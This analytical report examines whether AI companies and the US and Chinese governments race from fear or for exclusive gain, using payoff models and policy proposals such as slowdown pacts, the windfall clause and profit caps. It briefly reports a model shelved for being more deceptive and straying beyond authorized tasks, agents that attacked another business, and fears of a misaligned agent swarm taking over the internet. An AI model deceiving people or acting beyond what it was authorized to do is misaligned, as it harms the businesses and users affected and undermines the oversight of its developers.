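| OpenAI, August and September | Slowing work on Astra because of cybersecurity risks; pausing some development after the Hugging Face attack; admitting outside evaluators | Restraint by all leading companies |
| Anthropic, September | Admitting outside evaluators | Shared standards and limits on pace, then agreements with authoritarian governments |

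Leaders of the other top companies quickly agreed with Amodei. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators and said pacing had been a main topic of recent discussion inside OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk, who now runs the rival SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right". He also rents data center capacity to Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis thought the details needed work but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

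American antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, stood in the way of the second step. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18 four consumers sued the companies, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the consumers are seeking triple damages and cited the executives' own public statements as evidence.

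Going ahead despite that legal risk is better evidence of sincerity than writing an essay, but it is only modest evidence, because companies that wanted to limit competition for profit would have to take the same risk.

### Why a slowdown tests less than a halt

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This makes his proposal a much weaker test of motive than a verified mutual halt. If two developers in the simple contest agree to spend 10 each instead of 25, each saves 15 and still wins half the time, so even a developer racing for exclusive gains has reason to agree.

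| W and L | Full race | Agreed slowdown | Verified halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 and −50 | −25 | −10 | 0 |
| 0 and −100 | −75 | −60 | 0 |

All three types of developer prefer a coordinated slowdown to a full race, but the type that races purely for gain would refuse a halt. The firms in Loury's patent races would also have welcomed an agreement to spend less. Amodei expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve both commercial advantage and the American lead, so a company could support it without giving up hope of winning.

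A slowdown could also reduce shared danger, which seems to be Amodei's main concern. He fears that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, and he thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly lower the risk of a serious failure. He doesn't blame this danger on a careless rival, and his worry would remain even if OpenAI were as trustworthy as Anthropic. He mentions similar but milder incidents at Anthropic and asks every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

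After the essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for an end to sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. Anthropic thus appears to worry that China will win the race, while its worry about American competitors is the danger they all share. An agreement among American companies would ease the worry about shared danger, but it could increase the worry about China if Chinese companies caught up.

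In November, while proposing limits on AI capabilities, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That is closer to accepting a halt, but it covers only the case where building superintelligence means losing control of it. To pass the halt test, a company would have to be willing to give up a race that it might win safely.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks that the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also finds a widespread belief in the industry that if the technology can be invented, someone will eventually invent it, so an indefinite pause is impractical. Altman expressed much the same belief in 2015. People who believe this may refuse a halt because they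 don't expect one to last, even if they are racing entirely from fear.

### What restraint has cost so far

Both companies have begun to carry out their promise on evaluators. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The companies risk embarrassment and leaks, but the evaluators' presence doesn't slow them down. The evaluators matter mostly because a rival would need independent evidence before relying on any promise to go slower.

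OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than OpenAI's earlier model and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

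OpenAI's decision to cancel the release is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible. But a company that cared only about profit might also have held back a model that deceived its customers, and canceling one release doesn't mean that OpenAI slowed the research behind the next. The decision shows some willingness to make sacrifices for safety or reputation, but very little about whether OpenAI fears its rivals.

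Altman also announced in September that OpenAI would delay its first sale of shares to the public because of safety concerns. Martin reports that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown, but Altman had announced the delay over the weekend, before they fell, so it was not a response to the fall. Still, OpenAI only postponed the sale, and it had other reasons to avoid scrutiny from new shareholders, since its agents had recently attacked another business.

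Anthropic filed to go public on October 26. In a securities filing a week later, it reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. After an operating profit in the second quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares.

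Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company is relying on rapid growth or new investment to pay for it. Either the pursuit of exclusive gains or fear of a rival could explain such large commitments, but signing the contracts gives a company a new reason to refuse a halt.

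The developer from the start of this report, with a W of 70 and an L of −30, could expect −5 from racing and would have preferred to stop. If it has since promised to buy computers, and a halt would leave it with a bill of 20 for machines it could not use, the halt is now worth −20 and it prefers to race, although its hopes and fears have not changed. How far this applies to Anthropic depends on whether it could cancel its contracts, resell the capacity or use it to run its existing models. A slowdown would cause the same problem on a smaller scale if it delayed the revenue Anthropic needs to pay its suppliers.

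### Whether fear is a cover for profit

Several critics believe the calls to slow down serve the companies' commercial interests. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating economic power in Anthropic. The *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". The Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

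Other critics don't claim the fear is false. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The antitrust complaint doesn't allege that the companies invented their safety concerns either. A leading company that sincerely fears an accident may still propose a slowdown that protects its lead.

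In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the pause commitments the company had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, so they probably had different reasons for distrusting Anthropic.

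A developer that sincerely fears a shared danger may still race until a halt is in force, so racing while warning about the race does not prove that the warnings are a pretext. Anthropic can fairly use this defense for building advanced models while its rivals do the same. It would be a poor defense for opposing rules that slowed everyone equally, because those rules would remove the reason for racing.

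A company's lobbying is better evidence of a pretext than its product releases. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. Amodei answers the general charge in his essay, writing that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of "hype" or of trying to capture the regulators, and that it has tried to put "prudence over profit". Heck also asked for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models, which could include Anthropic's own. But even a rule that binds Anthropic could help it, because a rich company may be able to afford tests that a smaller competitor can't. A proposal that let others catch up, or that limited the leader first, would be more convincing.

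Share prices offer another rough test. If investors had thought the companies were forming a cartel, they might have expected higher profits, yet AI stocks fell. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet publicly traded, and many of the listed AI companies sell chips and data centers. Those suppliers would lose business from a slowdown whether its purpose was safety or profit.

Resignations from Anthropic are harder to explain as marketing. The researcher Jacob Coxon left in September because he believed that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He defended the company as trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Such a damaging admission suggests that at least some people inside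 the company mean what they say, though it does not show that their fears determine what the company does.

### Founders, staff and investors

The people behind a company can race for different reasons. *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Joe Benton, who also left Anthropic's safety staff in September. He wrote that many safety researchers at AI companies felt trapped, because less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped, but they might contribute to enormous harm if they continued. Their fear of who might replace them is a small-scale version of a developer's fear of a rival.

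The same reasoning lets an employee keep a well-paid job, so staying is weak evidence of fear. The reasoning also depends on how much one person can change. A researcher who designs a crucial safety test may have good reason to worry about a careless successor, but an engineer whose work many others could do equally well has less. The people who signed the July statement were self-selected, and nobody knows how many colleagues saw it and chose not to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, has since given talks to current AI company employees. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that people inside the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys".

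Founders can also want control, which is even easier than profit to keep from others. In the 2017 emails, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that he had shown them how much "absolute control" mattered to him, although he said he did not want it. They asked Altman why he needed to be chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which makes personal wealth a less likely explanation for their conduct. But they will keep control after giving the shares away, because a single share held through a company they own carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A separate trust elects most of the board. Founders might want this arrangement because they fear how others would use AI and want to stop shareholders from putting profit above safety, or because they simply want power. In either case, the trust's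 right to elect most of the board limits them only if its trustees are willing to overrule them.

Investors have the clearest gain motive, since most of them invest to earn a return. Mills reports that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will need steadily better models to justify their valuations and keep customers from switching to cheaper open-weight ones. In a January essay, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Quartz interpreted the essay partly as an attempt to position Anthropic.

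An investor with equal stakes in two rivals might not care which one won, but would lose if a halt kept both from earning the expected profits. That investor could still favor a slowdown if it saved more money than it cost in delayed sales. Anthropic's public shareholders will have almost no power to vote for a halt or a slowdown. They can still influence the company by selling their shares or refusing to buy more, because it has $895 billion in commitments and may need to raise money again.

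## Whether the United States and China race from fear

American AI companies that say they cannot slow down often cite China as the reason. This argument depends on what the Chinese government wants, and Chinese officials have to make a similar judgment about the American government. A government that races from fear should welcome a verified mutual halt, while one that wants a stronger position than any rival may well refuse. Neither government has had to answer such an offer, so the evidence of their motives comes from their plans, their spending and their reactions to weaker proposals.

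### American plans for dominance

*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. These gains are largely exclusive, since only one country can be dominant. But the plan also calls dominance a matter of national security, which suggests that the administration feared what another country would do with the lead.

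Most of the plan's measures remove obstacles for companies, for example by cutting regulation and speeding up permits for data centers. The companies pay for most of the race themselves, although the Defense Department agreed to contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them in mid-2025. Rendall and colleagues observe that the administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would do what its makers intended. A government that sees little shared danger has less reason to slow down, whatever its motive for racing.

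On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said winning would help the country deal with AI's risks.

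Trump was defending a lead, so his answer expresses some fear of loss, but he feared losing an exclusive advantage. If he also believes that a Chinese system would be more dangerous than an American one, he has a further reason for fear. The reporter had asked about a slowdown by the industry, though, so Trump was not refusing a mutual halt. A president who wanted only safety might also refuse to let American companies slow down alone.

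Vice President Vance gave a similar reason the next day. He said "we know that the Chinese are engaged in this long-term AI race" and that the United States had to stay ahead, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He did not endorse a pause.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Sanders has since called AI a "national emergency." If superintelligence endangers everyone, it matters little which country builds it. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the general call for a moratorium by saying the United States would lose its edge to China. Both sides could be right, since a pause might protect Americans from their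 own country's AI while leaving them more exposed to China's. Johnson's objection would be much weaker if China stopped too.

Trump had a chance to discuss mutual limits when President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is better evidence of a desire for primacy than his remarks to reporters, because China was in the talks and could have accepted limits too. It is not conclusive, though, since he may have doubted that China would keep its word.

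The administration's chip policy is hard to explain by fear alone. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that feared Chinese AI above all else would not normally let China buy the chips to build it. Officials have defended such sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That dependence would preserve an American advantage, but it would also give China a reason to fear the United States.

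### Chinese plans for using AI everywhere

China's government also set a goal of leadership in 2017, when it published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025, is mostly about using AI throughout the economy and public services. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets with models that trail the best American ones by several months.

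The Chinese government also funds AI development, and in January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Chinese companies invest far more. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and develops the Qwen models, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years. Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone. The gap may make China look less ambitious than it is, because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

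China's public diplomacy stresses cooperation. Three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. In September 2026 Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for "guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race," as *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports. At the Washington summit, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that the technology could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

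A government that fears losing a race might make these statements, but so might one that wants to win. China is behind and short of advanced chips, so it would gain from cooperation that gave it access to foreign technology, and from a slowdown that gave its companies time to catch up. An organization based in Shanghai would also give China more say over the rules. The proposals would be stronger evidence of fear if China offered something it would rather keep, such as inspections of its own data centers.

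### Why Beijing rejected the call to slow down

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay more mildly than news headlines suggested. In *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, Castillo and Chan (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson's complaint about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition." The spokesperson also called on all parties to develop AI openly and together, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The headlines made China appear to refuse restraint by reporting that Beijing had called Amodei's plan a "Cold War tactic" or a "Cold War script." The Associated Press traced a similar phrase, "Cold War playbook," to an editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper.

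The agreement the ministry turned down was unequal. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had also asked the United States not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. Amodei wanted China to cooperate eventually, but from a weaker position.

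Terms like these can make a frightened government refuse a halt. The developer with a W of 50 and an L of −50 preferred a halt to a race worth −25. If the halt included tighter limits on chips that left it 30 worse off than today, it would rather race, even though it would fear its rival just as much. China's response is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a halt on equal terms.

Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society, told Castillo and Chan that each country wants to make sure the other cannot establish a "tech chokepoint" over it. That fear helps explain why China's internet regulator, according to a September 2025 Financial Times report, told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government that feared dependence on the United States might accept slower progress to build up its own suppliers, while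 one that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would probably have bought every chip it could get.

Chinese commentators see fear on the American side too. Experts quoted by Qi in Global Times argued that Americans who want to slow down and those who want to press ahead both aim to contain China. They attributed this aim to anxiety about China's progress and a wish to preserve American "hegemony." State media have an obvious interest in this interpretation, but it shows how an American argument about safety can look from Beijing when the people making it also argue for keeping China behind.

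### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

The usual American account is that China wants to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that this account is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He disputes the claim that China is racing for superintelligence to gain lasting dominance, though he does not deny that it competes in AI. He also warns that the account could become true if China came to believe that the United States was racing for such dominance.

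Rendall and colleagues also conclude in their October 2026 paper that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." They find neither the public statements nor the conduct they would expect of such a race. They also point out that neither the United States nor China has imposed the level of secrecy and control over technology typical of the nuclear arms race. For example, Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models. A state trying to monopolize a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow this if it thought those models were close to being such a weapon.

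The open models are weaker evidence than they appear, because a company that is behind has little exclusive advantage to lose and can hurt the leaders by giving away what they sell. China might permit open releases now and forbid them once its companies take the lead.

Some Chinese companies do talk about superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it as the ultimate goal of AI development. The Chinese government may not share that goal, but it could adopt it, and it has more power over Alibaba than the White House has over Anthropic. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. If it is true, the developers could be trying to narrow the gap with American models,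 but copying a model is also a cheap way to get a useful product for the home market.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation about who promotes the story also doesn't show whether it is true. If China had a secret program, American officials and companies might well be the first to warn of it, and Chinese officials would be very unlikely to disclose it. The Soviet Union joined a ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its own program.

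A lack of visible signs that China is secretly racing should reassure an American analyst somewhat, but it leaves a real possibility that China is. Suppose the analyst initially puts that chance at 20%, and would expect to find no clear signs 95% of the time if China were not racing and half the time if it were and hid the program well. Finding none should lower the estimate to about 12%.

Critics of Ó hÉigeartaigh can also reply that a government's intentions may change faster than a rival can respond. The data centers and engineers that spread AI through an economy can also train more powerful models, so a government could change its goal without first building a separate industry. A dramatic advance in either country might persuade Chinese leaders that superintelligence was within reach.

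The strength of this reply depends on how much warning the United States would have. Chinese models are several months behind American ones, and China would need time to obtain more chips. The United States may therefore have the kind of warning that York thought it would have had with the hydrogen bomb. That warning would be less useful if AI systems soon sped up their own development, since a few months could then be decisive. But that danger is a reason to negotiate before either country has such systems.

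On present evidence, China competes hard, wants to lead and fears American control of key technology. The evidence that it has organized a national race to superintelligence is much weaker. Its companies may want to build superintelligence, and its government may yet decide to.

### What better information could change

If each government fears a rival that is not racing, they could be repeating the mistake of the missile gap, and accurate information might stop them. If either wants primacy for itself, learning that the other is peaceful would not be enough to stop it. In one case from the model in the August post about the prisoner's dilemma, a government values winning at 10, would lose 40 if its rival won, and faces a 20% risk of a disaster in which it would lose 100. It needs to be 62.5% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

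If that government started at even odds, intelligence that raised its confidence to 88% would change its decision. Now suppose it values winning at 60 because it wants primacy. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 28 to it, and mutual restraint is worth 0, so it would race even if it were certain the rival was peaceful.

Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, first models the United States and China as facing a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow faster if the countries cooperate than if they sabotage each other, but each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. For example, suppose both economies grow by 4% if neither country sabotages the other and by 1% if both do, while a lone saboteur's economy grows by 5% and its victim's doesn't grow at all. Each country would then sabotage even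 a rival that it knew to be peaceful, so reassurance would do little to prevent sabotage.

Root finds that new "wonder weapons," repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the competition worse, whereas growing shared dangers could make cooperation possible. In the example, suppose sabotage by either country created a danger as bad for both as losing two percentage points. The lone saboteur would end up with 3 instead of 5, less than the 4 it could have had by cooperating. The game would become a stag hunt, and evidence that the rival was peaceful would matter again. Whether the first version describes China depends on whether China would gain by attacking a rival that had stopped racing, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

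Accurate information can also make matters worse. If the United States wants primacy and China does not, a better understanding of American aims would give China more reason to race. Chinese leaders can learn from public sources that Trump thinks "whoever wins AI wins." The security dilemma usually involves states that misread each other's defensive measures, but misreading is less likely when a government announces that it wants dominance.

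What the governments learn also matters. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued talks on AI safety because the talks offered insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Such information can help a government compete without reducing its fear, and the formal models suggest that it can make a close race more dangerous. Evidence of the rival's plans is more likely to reduce that fear.

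The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. The two countries' agreement to set up an incident channel reveals little about their motives, because such a channel can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which both should want whether they race for gain or from fear.

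### Companies that cite China against regulation

Companies can benefit when governments fear a foreign rival. In a March 2025 proposal for the White House's Action Plan, OpenAI asked the government to shield AI companies from state laws and protect their right to train models on copyrighted material. It warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies did not, the race would effectively be over. Granting either request would have saved OpenAI money and legal trouble even if China had no AI industry.

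The administration's final plan discouraged federal agencies from giving AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules. That partly matched OpenAI's first request, but it does not show that OpenAI's warning persuaded anyone, because the administration already opposed much regulation and thousands of others had also sent in proposals.

Other executives have used similar arguments. In an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals," as Rendall and colleagues report. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, and complained about new rules in American states. Nvidia was then also seeking permission to sell more of its chips to China. One can believe that exports keep China dependent and that regulation holds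 America back, but both beliefs favored Nvidia's sales.

Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with past cases in which groups that had privileged information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies fit the description, since they know more than most officials about what their technology can do, but they know much less about Chinese intentions. Rendall and colleagues accept that some people who promote the race story probably believe it, though the public record seldom shows which ones do.

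In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, and one of its executives told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Its willingness to lose this revenue suggests that its concern about China is more than a lobbying tactic, although the ban also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from its models. Anthropic has also cited China while arguing for more regulation at home, so fear of a foreign rival does not always lead a company to oppose rules.

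Vance was suspicious of companies that asked for regulation, and IANS quotes him comparing their request to a "Trojan horse." He did not give a similar warning about companies that cite China to avoid regulation. Officials could test those companies by asking whether they would accept a rule if inspectors checked that Chinese developers followed it too. A company that objects only because it would fall behind China should have no reason to refuse.

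## Policies that make the gains less exclusive

A company that races for a prize has less reason to hurry if the loser gets part of it. In the simple contest at the start of this report, each of two developers spends a quarter of its stake, so each spends 25 if the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. If the winner has to pass 30 to the loser, winning is worth 70 and losing 30, so the stake falls from 100 to 40 and each side's spending from 25 to 10.

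A developer that races purely from fear, with a W of 0 and an L of −100, has no gains to share, so sharing gains leaves its spending at 25. The winner could compensate the loser out of wealth it already has, but money is unlikely to make up for being at the mercy of a hostile state.

The effect on the race also depends on who receives the money and who pays it:

| What happens to a prize of 100 | W | L | Stake | Spending by each | Expected payoff |
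|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps it all | 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| The winner passes 30 to the loser | 70 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| The winner pays 30 in tax or to charity | 70 | 0 | 70 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| A government gives the loser 30 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 17.5 | 47.5 |

Passing money to the loser works best because it both lowers the winner's payoff, W, and raises the loser's, L. But it also makes the race more profitable. A developer that expects 40 from racing has more to lose from a verified mutual halt than one that expects 25, so sharing can slow a race but make developers less willing to halt it. A firm with no chance of winning might also enter just to collect the loser's share, unless the agreement names the recipients in advance.

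### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise, long before they have a serious prospect of earning extremely large profits, to give away part of any they make. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In their example, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, when world output was $268 trillion, would give away about $488 billion.

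Such a promise is cheap to make in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1% chance of earning those profits, the expected cost in today's money is about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

The clause is meant mainly to reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs to AI, and it would do little to slow a race. In the example, the company gives away just under 10% of its profits, and the money goes to good causes rather than to its rivals. In the simple contest, giving away 10% of the prize would cut each side's spending only from 25 to 22.5.

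A much larger pledge could make a race safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) showed this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding such a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model. When everyone's capability is public in that model, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, which is the gap between winning and losing. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster.

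Now suppose both teams pledge half the prize to good causes, and each values a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps. A team benefits equally from the donation whether it wins or loses, so the teams compete only for the other half. This reduces their enmity to about 0.31, and the leader raises its safety to 0.64. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.51 even though it gives away half the prize, because its AI is much less likely to cause a disaster. With a pledge of 71%, the leader would choose complete safety and its expected payoff would be 0.71.

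Bova and colleagues found that companies have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. A leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe would only lose by signing. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed, so that some companies couldn't benefit while others paid.

In a typical case in Bova and colleagues' paper, two companies that don't yet know who is ahead would pledge the entire prize only if a donated dollar were worth at least about 60 cents to them. Investors may not value donations that highly. The paper also assumes that the prize consists of profits or something else that a winner can divide. But part of a team's enmity may be fear. A team that fears what its rival would do with advanced AI will still fear it even if the rival gives all its profits to charity.

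### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI tried a related idea in 2019, when it set up a company to raise money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes Altman explaining in 2020 that a successful company might capture "all future value in the universe", which no single group of investors should have.

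The cap on investors' returns gave OpenAI little reason to slow down. It applied only after investors had become enormously rich, and any excess would go to OpenAI's own nonprofit, which would receive it only if OpenAI succeeded.

In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would remove the cap. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), he wrote that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. Fortune (2025) reports that he also expected the new structure to give OpenAI access to more capital. A company that voluntarily caps returns will struggle to raise the money it needs to keep up with rivals that offer investors more.

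OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the cap and instead received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

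The Foundation probably gains from this exchange if OpenAI is moderately successful and loses if OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the case the cap was meant for. Suppose the old caps would have let investors keep $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI earned $1.2 trillion for its owners, the Foundation would have received $200 billion under the caps, and would now receive 26%, or $312 billion. If OpenAI earned $5 trillion, the Foundation would have received $4 trillion, and would now receive $1.3 trillion plus the value of the warrant.

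Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant may also lead the Foundation to favor speed over caution. This matters because a Foundation committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model the committee considers unsafe.

Little of the money has reached the public so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. But it had held its new shares for only two months by the end of that year, and it has promised to spend $25 billion.

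### Taxes and second prizes

A government could reduce the winner's gain without waiting for companies to volunteer. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) modeled teams that try to maximize their chance of winning by investing as much as they can without expecting a loss. AGI is so hard to build in this model that even a team without rivals may fail.

Suppose the prize is $100 million, no team can have more than an 80% chance of success, and technical difficulty lowers a team's chances as much as $10 million of spending by a rival would. The strongest team then invests $70 million and has a 70% chance of success. A 50% tax on the winner would cut its investment to $30 million and its chance to 60%. At a tax of 87.5% or more, nobody would invest.

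Naudé and Dimitri recommend setting the tax according to how safe the AI is, from 0% for the safest to 100% for the most dangerous. Tax officials would need a reliable measure of safety, and after a real catastrophe there might be nothing left to tax. A country that taxed its own companies might also help foreign ones overtake them. The tax works in the model because teams have to break even, but a government that races out of fear can keep funding a project that loses money.

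A second prize has the opposite effect in this model. If a team also has up to a 20% chance of a partial success worth $50 million, the strongest team raises its investment from $70 million to $80 million. In the table above, a government's payment to the loser reduced spending. The results differ because the loser in the table gets the payment however little it spends, whereas a team in this model has to invest for a chance at the second prize. Naudé and Dimitri still favor second prizes because they expect more investment to produce better research, but they acknowledge that it also makes AGI more likely.

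Lower rewards deter useful work as well as haste. The 50% tax in the example makes success less likely even if the AI would have been safe and beneficial. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found a similar problem with punishment. In its simulations, careful developers could slow down careless ones, for instance by refusing to work with them, but this sometimes held back progress that would have benefited everyone. Rewarding other careful developers, such as by sharing knowledge or staff, could make development safer and faster. Governments could likewise reserve tax breaks or contracts for companies that meet safety standards, although they would have to measure safety.

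### Letting rivals own shares

Rivals can also share the gains by owning part of each other. In the simple contest, if each developer's owners hold 20% of the other developer, winning is worth 80 to them and losing is worth 20. The stake, which is the difference between the two, falls to 60, and spending falls to 15. Spending falls even if the owners pay full price for the shares, because they have paid that price whether they win or lose.

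*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors worldwide. Even rival governments could buy shares, up to a limit of perhaps 20% per country. Shares with extra votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalize these companies or impose special taxes on them.

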